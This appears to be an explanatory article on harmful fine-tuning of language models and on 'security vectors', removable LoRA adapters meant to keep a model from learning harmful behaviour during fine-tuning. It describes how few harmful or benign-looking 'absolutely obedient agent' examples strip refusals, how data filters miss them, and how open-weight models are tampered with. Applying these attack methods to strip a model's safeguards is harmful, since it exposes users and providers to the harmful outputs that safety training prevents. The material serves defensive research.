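# Removable safety parameters that keep fine-tuning from teaching harmful behaviour

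## Harmful fine-tuning and the idea of a removable add-on

A removable safety add-on is a small set of extra parameters that a developer attaches to a language model during fine-tuning and removes before anyone uses the model. With the add-on attached, the model already shows some behaviour the developer does not want, such as helping with crimes. This is meant to keep the rest of the model from changing much in response to harmful training examples, while still letting it learn from the others. *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) described such an add-on, called "security vectors". *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested several similar add-ons on nine training set-ups.

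### What a model learns from an example

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Its parameters, the billions of numbers in its weight matrices, determine those probabilities. Pre-training sets the parameters using a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset, usually prompts paired with the desired answers, so that the model learns, for example, to write in a company's house style or turn plain-language questions into database queries.

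Developers normally do some safety training before they let customers fine-tune a model. The two usual methods are instruction tuning, which fine-tunes the model on pairs of instructions and good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to guide the updates. This training mostly makes the model inclined to refuse harmful requests. The model still has most of the knowledge from pre-training that it would use to answer them.

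Each training step starts from a measure of error, the loss. For every token of the target answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A token at probability 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a token at probability 0.01 costs about 4.6. The gradient states, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved. Training moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Zhou and colleagues write the update as

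Δθ = −η ∇L(f(X; θ), Y)

where θ stands for the parameters, f(X; θ) for the model's prediction on prompt X, Y for the target answer, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. A small error gives a small gradient. At the model's output the relation is exact: the push on the score of the correct token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability that the token already had. So the push is 0.99 for the token at 0.01 and 0.1 for the token at 0.9. (Adam and similar optimisers rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, which makes the link between error and update looser in practice than in the formula.)

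An answer that the model would have given anyway produces little loss, so training on it teaches the model almost nothing. Unlikely answers change the model more, which is a problem for safety training. A model that reliably refuses gives very low probability to a harmful answer, so a harmful example produces a large loss and a large update.

### How few harmful examples it takes

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six safety-trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They ran each combination of model and number of requests three times, then tested the resulting models on harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and counted the fluent refusals. The table gives a selection of their results, with ranges over the runs.

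| Model | Harmful examples | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 92–96% | 0–5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 93–94% | 5–13% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 97–99% | 0–2% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 99–100% | 1–5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 99–100% | 10–18% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 100 | 99–100% | 0–2% |

Results varied when models were fine-tuned on very few harmful examples. In one set of runs, OLMo-2-13B withstood both five and ten examples, but in a separate sweep it failed every time with ten. No model in that sweep withstood 25 or more, and after 100 examples no model refused more than 6% of the requests. Llama-Guard, a classifier, rated 84 to 98% of the answers after 100 examples as unsafe. All the harmful examples came from a single dataset, so the exact thresholds may differ for other kinds of harm.

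The vulnerability has been known since 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues demonstrated it on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5 and reported the share rated 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20 in OpenAI fees. On Llama-2, ten examples (five parameter updates) raised it from 0.3% to 50%, and 100 examples raised it to 80%.

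The training data does not have to look harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations, none with toxic content, in which the model plays an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent requests. Ten passes of training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses to 87.3%. Even one pass on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama-2.

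A customer who checks only whether the model has learned the task will not notice that it has also become more willing to comply with harmful requests. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, once with the problems alone and once with 100 harmful examples mixed in. Adding the harmful examples lowered accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.7%, but raised compliance with harmful requests from 7.6% to 93.6%. Across three models and two tasks, mixed data produced compliance of 94 to 99% with hardly any change in the task score.

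One remedy is to filter the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues tested this, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17% of their 100 explicitly harmful requests, and none of the tools they tried, including GPT-4, flagged the obedient-agent conversations. Another remedy is to repeat the safety training after fine-tuning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, objected that this costs too much to do for every customer and may damage what the customer paid for. Zhang and colleagues have since weakened that objection by training Llama 3 8B further on one well-chosen refusal, which brought it back to 0% compliance with its task score intact. A removable add-on therefore has to compete with a repair that needs only one example. Its advantage is that the harm should never enter the model's own parameters.

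### Who runs the training

Whether a removable add-on can help depends on who controls the fine-tuning run. It can help a provider who trains on a customer's data or a developer whose own data is contaminated. It can't protect against an outsider who has a copy of the weights, because the outsider can train without it.

A provider such as OpenAI accepts a dataset from a customer, fine-tunes its own model on it and serves the result from its own machines. The customer chooses only the data, so the provider controls the algorithm and its settings and can attach whatever it likes to the model during training. Some customers upload harmful examples on purpose, but Huang and colleagues think it is more common for customers to upload them because they did not or could not inspect the data they had collected. Either way, the provider serves the harmful answers and may be liable for them.

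A developer with contaminated data has a problem even without an attacker, because the same examples teach both wanted and unwanted behaviour. Removing the bad examples would also remove the wanted lesson. Riché and colleagues built such a case by having a model translate a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports into French. Every example encouraged both the desired behaviour, answering in French, and the undesired one, emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data.

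The outlook is poor for removable add-ons and other defences on models with public weights. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that any defence applied during fine-tuning requires central control of the fine-tuning. They tried nine ways of tampering on 21 open-weight models, searching over 40 settings for each pairing of model and method. All 21 models, including five that had defences trained into them beforehand, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while losing at most a tenth of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

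Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish four kinds of access an attacker may have: slipping examples into the training data, editing the weights directly, publishing a tampered adapter, and uploading data through a provider's fine-tuning interface. The defender controls the training run only in the first and last cases, so a removable add-on is relevant only to those.

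A hostile customer is still a harder case than a careless one. Such a customer cannot detach the add-on, but can choose how much harmful data to send and what kind. Lee and colleagues found that the amount mattered for a different defence, which freezes the lower 18 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B during fine-tuning. When 5% of the training data was harmful, the model still refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests and learned its task. At 15%, it refused only 8 to 14%. They concluded that freezing protects a customer whose data is slightly contaminated by accident, but does not protect against someone who chooses how much of the data is harmful. An add-on that works well on accidentally harmful data could still fail against a hostile customer for the same reason.

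### LoRA, and why an add-on can come out again

Most of the add-ons in this field are LoRA adapters. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised low-rank adaptation to make fine-tuning cheaper, with no thought of safety. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀, which has d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and adds a second path beside it:

h = W₀x + BAx

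Here h is the layer's output, B is a matrix of d rows and r columns, and A is a matrix of r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. (A constant factor, α/r, scales the added term.)

The adapter saves parameters because of the shape of its two matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8. The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters, while the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the full matrix. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

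For a removable add-on, LoRA's separation of the adapter from the model's own parameters, the backbone, matters more than its efficiency. Removing the adapter means dropping the term BAx. If the two have been merged, subtracting BA recovers the backbone's matrix. Hu and colleagues train the adapter and freeze the backbone, but the reverse is also possible. The security vectors method does both in turn. First the adapter learns harmful behaviour while the backbone is frozen. Then the backbone learns from the customer's data with the adapter frozen but still attached.

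With the adapter attached, the model already gives high probability to harmful answers. A harmful example in the customer's data therefore produces little loss, and because small errors lead to small updates, it barely changes the backbone. An example of the customer's real task still produces its usual loss, so the backbone learns from it. The adapter is removed after training, which also removes the harmful behaviour if the method has worked.

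Each step of that argument can fail. The adapter has to predict the harmful answers in the customer's data, which will differ from the ones it was trained on. It must also leave predictions on harmless examples largely unchanged, or it would distort what the backbone learns from them. Finally, the backbone has to work properly without the adapter, which was present at every step of its fine-tuning. Subtracting BA removes the adapter exactly, but the two may have come to depend on each other.

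Other researchers attach parameters that carry safe behaviour, such as refusals, and leave them in place when the model is in use. The engineering can look almost identical, but the logic is the opposite, because the protection lasts only as long as the add-on stays attached.

### What counts as success

A removable add-on is meant to make a model resist learning one specific behaviour during fine-tuning while it still learns the rest. This limits the method, because somebody has to foresee the behaviour and collect examples of it before the add-on can be built.

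*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for a defence against harmful fine-tuning: resistance, stability, trainability and generalisation. Resistance means that the model's harmfulness after training stays below a limit the defender sets. In the strong form, it stays there however long training continues; in the weak form, crossing the limit takes more training than an attacker has the resources for. Stability means that the defended model does about as well as the undefended one on general tests. Trainability means that it can still learn a harmless task in about the same number of steps. Generalisation means that the defence also works against harmful data the defender has never seen.

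Rosati and colleagues treat trainability as optional, because a model that cannot learn anything new is at least safe from harmful training. That makes sense for a developer who is about to publish weights, but not for a provider who sells fine-tuning. Riché and colleagues point out that a learning rate of zero prevents all harm but is useless. They also warn that some methods limit how far the model generalises anything it learns, good or bad. These methods look strong in an experiment where only the undesired behaviour could spread beyond the training examples. Riché and colleagues therefore pair an undesired behaviour with a desired one that should also spread, and score both in their experiments.

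An experiment on a removable add-on needs to remove the add-on after training, then measure how often that same model behaves harmfully, how well it performs the new task, and how much general ability it has kept. The natural baseline is direct fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning on the same data with no defence. Without this baseline, a low rate of harmful behaviour is hard to interpret, because the data may not have been very damaging.

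Generalisation is the hardest of the four to test fairly. The easier test uses fresh examples from the same source, such as one set of toxic text to build the defence and another for the attack. The harder test changes the kind of harm, so a defence built on toxic text has to withstand training on answers to criminal requests. Rosati and colleagues recommend running both, but leave open how well a defence can realistically be expected to do on the harder one.

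## How security vectors are trained, attached and removed

Despite the name, a security vector is a LoRA adapter. Zhou and colleagues adapted the idea behind it from a method for protecting photographs.

### From unlearnable images to unlearnable behaviour

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted people to be able to post pictures online that no company could usefully train on. They add faint noise to each picture, computed so that an image classifier gives the picture its correct label with almost no error. Training then finds little to correct, and the classifier learns little from the picture itself. To find the noise they solve

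min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ min over δ of L(f′(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is an image, y its label, δ the noise, f′ the classifier used for making the noise, θ that classifier's parameters, L the loss and E the average over the dataset. The limit ε keeps the noise invisible. In most of their experiments no pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255.

Both minimisations lower the same loss. The inner one fits the noise to the current classifier, and the outer one trains the classifier further, so the noise must keep working as the classifier changes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the procedure trains the classifier for ten steps, updates the noise on every image, and repeats.

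A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images classified 94.95% of test images correctly, but only 19.93% when each training image carried its own noise designed to reduce the training error. Random noise applied image by image did not have this effect, and neither did noise designed to increase the error, so the low loss seems to matter more than the disturbance. Huang, Ma and colleagues also mixed these protected images with clean ones. When 80% of the images were protected, accuracy was 86.85%, about 2.5 points higher than the 84.30% for a network trained on the clean 20% alone. A security vector needs the same selectivity on mixed data, so that the model learns almost nothing from the harmful examples and still learns as usual from the rest.

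The protection was much weaker against adversarial training, which trains on deliberately perturbed copies of the images and brought accuracy back to about 85%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) attributes this to the loss, which is low on the protected image but can rise sharply again on a perturbed copy. Security vectors face a similar risk, though the comparison is an inference. The adapter makes the harmful loss low for one set of backbone weights, and fine-tuning then changes those weights.

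Text has no counterpart to invisible noise in images, because changing a word is visible. Zhou and colleagues therefore moved the error-reducing part from the data into the model. This suits a fine-tuning provider, who controls the training but not the data, unlike a photographer, who controls the data but not the training. Because the error-reducing part is in the model, one adapter acts on every example in the customer's dataset, including examples the provider has never seen.

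### Training the adapter on harmful examples

Zhou and colleagues trained the adapter on 100 question-and-answer pairs from Anthropic's Red Team dataset, a collection of conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from language models. They kept only single-turn conversations whose scores in the dataset indicated strong harm, and used none of the 100 pairs in later fine-tuning or testing.

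With the backbone frozen, they train the adapter to lower the ordinary language-modelling loss on these pairs:

L = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | X, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁; θ, θₛ)

Here X is the harmful request, yⱼ is the j-th token of the harmful answer, and P is the probability that the backbone and adapter together assign to that token. θ and θₛ are the parameters of the backbone and the adapter, and training updates only θₛ.

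The adapter has rank 64 and an alpha of 16, so the model multiplies the adapter's output by 16/64, or 0.25, before adding it. Zhou and colleagues train the adapter for ten passes over the data with the AdamW optimiser, in batches of 32, at a learning rate of 0.001 that falls linearly. One hundred examples make four batches per pass, or roughly 40 steps in total. These settings come from the version published in the Findings of the ACL in 2024. The first version, from 2023, used 30 passes and had no term to protect unrelated text.

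Training a security vector requires examples of the behaviour it targets, but that behaviour need not be harmful in the usual sense. To make a security vector for hallucination, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 write confident wrong answers to factual questions and trained a second adapter on 100 of them.

### Preparing the adapter for a changing backbone

An adapter trained this way fits the backbone as it was before fine-tuning. Once the customer's data starts to change the backbone, the same adapter may no longer produce harmful answers reliably, and the harmful loss would go up again. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by borrowing the double minimisation from the work on images:

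min over θ of E₍X,Y₎ [ min over θₛ of L(f(X; θ; θₛ), Y) ]

The average is over the harmful pairs of request X and answer Y, and f(X; θ; θₛ) is the backbone's prediction with the adapter attached. The adapter replaces the noise. The inner minimisation trains the adapter to predict the harmful answers, and the outer one trains the backbone on the same answers.

This phase begins after 80% of the training steps, so it covers only about the last eight of an estimated 40. The adapter takes three steps for each step the backbone takes, which gives it time to catch up. Huang, Ma and colleagues did the reverse, taking ten classifier steps between updates of the noise. The phase seems to help despite being short, since protection weakened when Zhou and colleagues left it out.

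The changes to the backbone in this phase are a by-product. Zhou and colleagues say the purpose is to simulate parameter updates, which suggests that the customer's fine-tuning should start from the original backbone. If a provider kept the changes, the customer would receive a model that had already had some harmful training.

This phase is also in tension with the reasoning behind the method. If low loss keeps the backbone from changing, the simulated updates will be small, because the adapter already predicts most of the harmful answers by then, and the adapter will get little practice with a changed backbone. If the updates are large, low loss does not prevent change as well as the argument requires. This is an inference from the two ideas, and which possibility is closer to the truth partly depends on the choice of optimiser, discussed below.

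### Limiting the effect on unrelated text

An adapter trained only on harmful answers may also change the model's answers to harmless requests. Suppose the backbone gives the next token in a customer's task a probability of 0.05, and the adapter raises this to 0.5. During fine-tuning, the backbone would learn only the remaining improvement, and removing the adapter would take away the part it had supplied.

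To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues add a penalty on the difference between the model's predictions with and without the adapter:

min over θₛ of E_X [ KL( f(X; θ), f(X; θ; θₛ) ) ]

The average here is over prompts that have nothing to do with the undesired behaviour. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P, Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

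where Pᵢ is the probability of token i without the adapter and Qᵢ is its probability with the adapter. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the prompts, Zhou and colleagues drew 200 random samples from LIMA, a dataset of general instructions and answers. They minimise the penalty together with the harmful loss, with a coefficient of 0.01.

The penalty is light. In the example above, treating all the other tokens as one, the divergence is about 0.49, which adds 0.005 to the total loss. A single harmful token with a probability of 0.98 adds 0.02. The penalty can still have an effect towards the end of training, when the harmful loss is also small. When Zhou and colleagues removed the penalty, the model resisted harmful behaviour even better but learned its new task less well, as one would expect from an adapter that interferes with everything.

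Two details make the published setting easier than a provider's would be. In some experiments the customer's task was LIMA itself, so the penalty had used prompts from the same source as the task. A real customer's data could be much further from general instructions, and there is no guarantee that the adapter would leave predictions on it unchanged. Zhou and colleagues also lowered the coefficient to 0.005 for the mixture of LIMA with 1,000 harmful examples. The coefficient is applied when the adapter is trained, so they presumably trained a separate adapter for that mixture. A provider has to train the adapter before knowing how much harmful data will arrive.

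### Fine-tuning with the adapter attached, then removing it

The provider now attaches the finished adapter, freezes it and fine-tunes the backbone on the customer's data:

θ* = argmin over θ of E₍X,Y₎ [ L(f(X; θ; θₛ*), Y) ]

An asterisk marks parameters after training, so θₛ* is the trained adapter and θ* is the fine-tuned backbone. The pairs X and Y now come from the customer's dataset, which contains both harmful and harmless examples, and nobody has to label which are harmful.

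Training computes gradients by tracing the output error back through both the adapter and the backbone, but it changes only the backbone's matrices. Zhou and colleagues update the whole backbone with Adafactor, an optimiser that needs little memory, again at a learning rate of 0.001 and in batches of 32. They make ten passes over a set of 100 harmful examples (about 40 steps) and five over a set of 1,000 (about 160 steps).

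After training, the provider removes the adapter and serves only the fine-tuned backbone, f(X; θ*), which has the same size and speed as the original model.

The KL penalty also matters after the adapter is removed. If the adapter changed almost nothing on harmless prompts, what the backbone learned with it attached should still work without it. This too is reasonable to expect but not guaranteed, because the penalty only compares predictions from the backbone before the customer's data changed it.

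### A worked example

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, write the gradient on the token scores (logits) as the model's distribution minus the target distribution. If the model gives the correct token probability p, the gradient on that token's logit is p − 1. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes the logit up in proportion to 1 − p.

The table applies this to the first token of a harmful answer, where a safe model would start a refusal instead, and to a token from the customer's harmless task. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

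| Token to be learned | Adapter | Probability p | Loss | Gradient p − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a harmful answer | Off | 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.99 |
| Opening of a harmful answer | On | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Part of a harmless task | Off | 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.95 |
| Part of a harmless task | On | 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.95 |

The adapter makes the harmful gradient about fifty times smaller. If the KL penalty has worked, the harmless gradient stays the same.

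Even a gradient of −0.02 changes the backbone slightly at each step, and these small pushes add up. Fifty of them equal one push from the undefended model, and the run on 1,000 harmful examples has about 160 steps. But the push also weakens as training goes on, so the total slowdown is greater than fiftyfold. This is easier to see in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and +3.9 at 0.98. Suppose the backbone's and adapter's contributions to the log-odds add. For the bare backbone to comply half the time, fine-tuning has to raise its log-odds by 4.6. In direct fine-tuning, the push starts at 0.99 and is still 0.5 when the backbone gets there. With the adapter attached, it starts at 0.02 and drops to 0.0002, because the combined model is by then almost certain of the harmful answer. With only two possible tokens and plain gradient descent, the same change to the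 backbone takes about 860 times as many steps.

This calculation is an illustration, not a result from Zhou and colleagues. The factor depends heavily on how well the adapter predicts the customer's harmful data. If the adapter raises the probability of an unfamiliar kind of harmful answer only to 0.5, the factor falls from 860 to about 18. Qi and colleagues needed only five updates to bring Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to 50%, so with a factor of 18 the model would reach that rate in about 90 updates.

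A probability of 0.98 is also unrealistic for most of the tokens in an answer. An adapter trained on 100 examples can make the model comply with a request to explain how to pick a lock, but it can't predict the exact words of an explanation it has never seen. Those words will continue to produce loss, and the backbone will learn something from them. The method can still work if the adapter accounts for the switch from refusing to complying, and what is left to learn is mainly wording and detail. An analysis by Huang, Chen and Dong gives this some theoretical support. It finds that a change in a token's probability affects the model's overall alignment in proportion to how likely the model is to produce the text before that token. A backbone that still opens with a refusal rarely reaches the later tokens of a harmful answer, so learning them should have little effect on its alignment.

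The argument is weakest for data that looks harmless. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken refusals. The adapter is supposed to leave the gradients from such data at full size, and those gradients change parameters that also affect answers to harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues report protection on such data too, including the obedient-agent conversations, but small harmful gradients alone don't explain it. An adapter trained to comply may also make obedient answers more likely, so that the model has less to learn from these conversations.

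### When a small gradient means a small update

In plain gradient descent, a small gradient produces a small update. Huang, Ma and colleagues trained their image classifiers with a close variant, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales the gradient before updating the parameters, so a small gradient need not produce a small update.

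Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, m, and another of the squared gradient, v. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/√v. As Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, point out, multiplying every gradient by a factor c multiplies m by c and v by c², so the factor cancels. If an add-on made every gradient fifty times smaller from the first step to the last, Adam would take exactly the same steps as before. *Unit Scaling* (2023) spells out the condition that the factor must stay constant throughout training. (The method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), which rescales gradients on purpose, includes a modified optimiser to stop Adam from undoing the change.)

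Adafactor, which Zhou and colleagues used on the backbone, has the same property. It divides the gradient by the square root of a running average of its squares, estimated from the row and column totals of each weight matrix (Shazeer and Stern, 2018). When this works as intended, the typical size of the rescaled update is close to 1. Adafactor shrinks larger updates but has no rule that keeps small gradients small. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 10⁻³⁰ to the squared gradients, which is far too small to matter here. On the first step, the running average contains only the current gradient's squares, so even a tiny gradient produces a step of normal length.

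This is a serious objection to the argument as Zhou and colleagues state it when the data is purely harmful. If an optimiser took equal steps in the same direction regardless of the gradient's size, the factor of 860 in the example would fall to 1. Yet their models stayed safe after training on only harmful examples, so something other than the length of the steps must have protected them.

The most likely explanation is that rescaling restores the length of an update but not its direction. In an answer, one or two tokens determine whether the model complies, and perhaps a hundred determine the wording. Suppose the adapter raises the probability of the decisive token to 0.98 and that of the others to an average of 0.6. The gradient on the decisive token's logit then has a size of 0.02, compared with an average of 0.4 for the others. Adafactor scales them all up together, so most of the step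 changes the wording. In direct fine-tuning, the decisive token's gradient has a size of 0.99 and makes up a much larger share of the step. This explanation is an inference, and nobody has measured the effect for security vectors. If it is right, the harmful gradient has to be small relative to the other gradients in the same batch, and its absolute size hardly matters.

Inconsistent gradients may also help, because steps partly cancel when successive batches push a parameter in different directions. Forty steps in random directions move a parameter about six step-lengths, compared with 40 if they all go the same way. Adam also shortens its steps when gradients conflict, because they cancel in the average m but not in v. Kingma and Ba note that this typically happens near an optimum, which is roughly where the adapter puts the model on harmful data. Shazeer and Stern's Adafactor doesn't average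 gradients, so its individual steps stay long even when gradients conflict.

The argument is stronger for mixed data. Suppose half of a batch is harmful and half harmless, with the gradients from the table, and both halves affect the same parameters. Without the adapter, the harmful half contributes 0.99 of a total gradient of 1.94, or 51%. With the adapter, it contributes 0.02 of 0.97, or 2%. Adafactor divides both halves' gradients by the same number, which the harmless gradients largely determine, so the harmful share stays at 2%.

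This advantage could be lost in two ways, both inferred from how the optimisers work. First, some parameters may matter for harmful answers but hardly at all for the customer's task. Their running averages would contain little except harmful gradients, which the optimiser would scale up. Adam is more exposed to this than Adafactor because it keeps a separate average for each parameter, while Adafactor's averages draw on whole rows and columns. Second, the harmful examples' share of the gradient can change during training. Once the backbone has learned the customer's task to a probability of 0.98, the harmless gradient has also shrunk to −0.02, and the harmful examples again contribute half of the total. Long training on an easy task would therefore be a hard test for the method, although the falling learning rate that Zhou and colleagues use makes these late steps smaller.

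### Evidence from related methods

Experiments with two related methods bear on whether low loss protects the model. One is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction that asks for the undesired behaviour during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) give almost the same explanation for this method as Zhou and colleagues give for security vectors: if a model already shows the undesired trait to the degree that the training data rewards, training doesn't push it further towards that trait. Their mathematical model predicts that instructions that bring out the trait more strongly should leave less of it after training, and their experiments supported this. By analogy, a security vector should protect better the more reliably it produces the harmful behaviour.

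*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared inoculation prompting with preventative steering, which adds a fixed vector for the undesired trait to the model's internal activations during fine-tuning only. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers written in an "evil" persona and measured whether the gradient pushed the activations towards that persona. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss on the evil answers and reduced this push to nearly zero, as expected from the small-gradient argument. Preventative steering could raise the loss at strengths that still protected the model, and it reversed the push, so training on evil answers moved the activations away from the persona.

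Low loss is therefore not necessary for protection, at least with steering. Grant and colleagues also changed the direction of the push during training, and the model acquired more or less of the trait accordingly. But when they removed this part of the gradient, steering still gave some protection and inoculation prompting worked as well as before, so the push along this one direction does not fully explain either method. Security vectors resemble inoculation prompts more than they resemble steering, since Zhou and colleagues train them to lower the loss on harmful answers. A comparable measurement on a security vector would show whether the harmful part of the gradient shrinks relative to the rest or whether the adapter turns it in another direction.

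## Security vectors compared with direct fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues tested security vectors mainly on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which Meta had already safety-trained, and the base version, which had only been pre-trained. They also ran a smaller test on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen-7B-Chat. All these models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than current ones. In each experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the original model directly and another with the adapter attached. They then removed the adapter and gave both copies the same tests.

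### The data and the scoring

The harmful training data were sets of 100 and 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from the Red Team dataset, which also supplied the adapter's training examples. Zhou and colleagues also used the ten "absolutely obedient agent" conversations, which contain nothing harmful, and 100 confident wrong answers written by GPT-4.

The chat model's new task was ProQA, a set of 100 questions about invented people. The model has to answer a question such as "Who is John Smith?" with a bracketed list of name, age, occupation, nationality and home, and the score is the percentage of answers that match exactly. Zhou and colleagues test on the training questions, so a score of 100 shows that the model memorised the facts and the format, but not that it can use the format for anyone else. The base model's new task was general instruction-following, which it learned from LIMA. The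 test was MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that a judge model scores from 1 to 10. MT-Bench is the better test of learning because its questions are not in the training data.

Two further tests measured general ability: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM, which has school mathematics problems.

To measure harm, Zhou and colleagues used another 100 instructions from the Red Team dataset and two sets from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). CoNa has 178 requests for hateful speech, and Controversial has 40 instructions on subjects such as vaccination and immigration. They gave GPT-3.5 each instruction and answer with a provider's usage policy, and it explained its reasoning and scored the answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The harmful score is the average, and the harmful rate is the share of answers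 that scored 5. Answers that scored 4 also contain prohibited content but count only towards the harmful score.

Zhou and colleagues took the judge's instructions from Qi and colleagues, who had checked them with GPT-4 as the judge. On 400 answers, GPT-4 and human raters agreed moderately on the exact score (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and well on whether an answer was harmful at all (0.79). Zhou and colleagues relied on that check but used GPT-3.5 as their judge. There is some evidence that GPT-3.5 can judge answers adequately. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024), it agreed with human annotators on 96% of answers, though with different instructions and only the categories harmful and not harmful.

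*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the same instructions with GPT-4o. For 99% of requests, GPT-4o scored each of four harmful answers higher than a refusal. But it also gave high scores to useless answers. Repeating the request scored 4.7 on average, and "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it scored 5. Low scores for a model that refuses are therefore fairly trustworthy, but high scores after direct fine-tuning may overstate the harm.

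Another judge could still have produced different numbers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judge models and found that they often disagreed about the same answer, though less about violence and crime than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Fine-tuning changes a model's style, which can also affect a judge's verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

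### Results on a safety-trained model

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. In each pair, the first figure is for direct fine-tuning and the second for fine-tuning with the security vector. The harmful scores and rates are for the 100 red-team instructions.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful score | Harmful rate | ProQA | MMLU | GSM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.00 | 0% | 0 | 45.79 | 22.21 | 6.94 |
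| 10 obedient-agent conversations | 4.54 / 1.03 | 84% / 0% | 0 / 0 | 45.71 / 45.44 | 21.22 / 22.36 | 4.97 / 6.34 |
| 100 harmful | 4.28 / 1.01 | 73% / 0% | 0 / 0 | 45.85 / 46.30 | 21.01 / 21.60 | 6.38 / 6.67 |
| 1,000 harmful | 4.38 / 1.02 | 72% / 0% | 0 / 0 | 46.04 / 46.30 | 19.56 / 20.54 | 6.21 / 6.76 |
| ProQA | 1.39 / 1.03 | 6% / 0% | 100 / 100 | 45.53 / 45.91 | 23.27 / 22.44 | 3.80 / 6.01 |
| ProQA + 100 harmful | 3.86 / 1.06 | 62% / 0% | 100 / 100 | 46.09 / 46.31 | 19.18 / 20.24 | 5.17 / 6.59 |
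| ProQA + 1,000 harmful | 4.32 / 1.17 | 72% / 0% | 97 / 100 | 46.04 / 45.87 | 19.02 / 19.86 | 5.66 / 6.69 |

The security vector prevented almost all of the harm. An average of 1.01 on 100 instructions means that one answer scored 2 and the other 99 scored 1. Results on CoNa and Controversial were similar. Whichever dataset the researchers used for fine-tuning, none of the protected model's answers to the 318 test instructions scored 5, so the true rate of such answers to instructions like these is probably below 1%.

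A model can have a harmful rate of zero without refusing every time. After fine-tuning on ProQA mixed with 1,000 harmful examples, the average harmfulness score was 1.17, so between 6 and 17 of the 100 answers must have scored above 1. That mixture was 91% harmful, and the model still learned all of ProQA.

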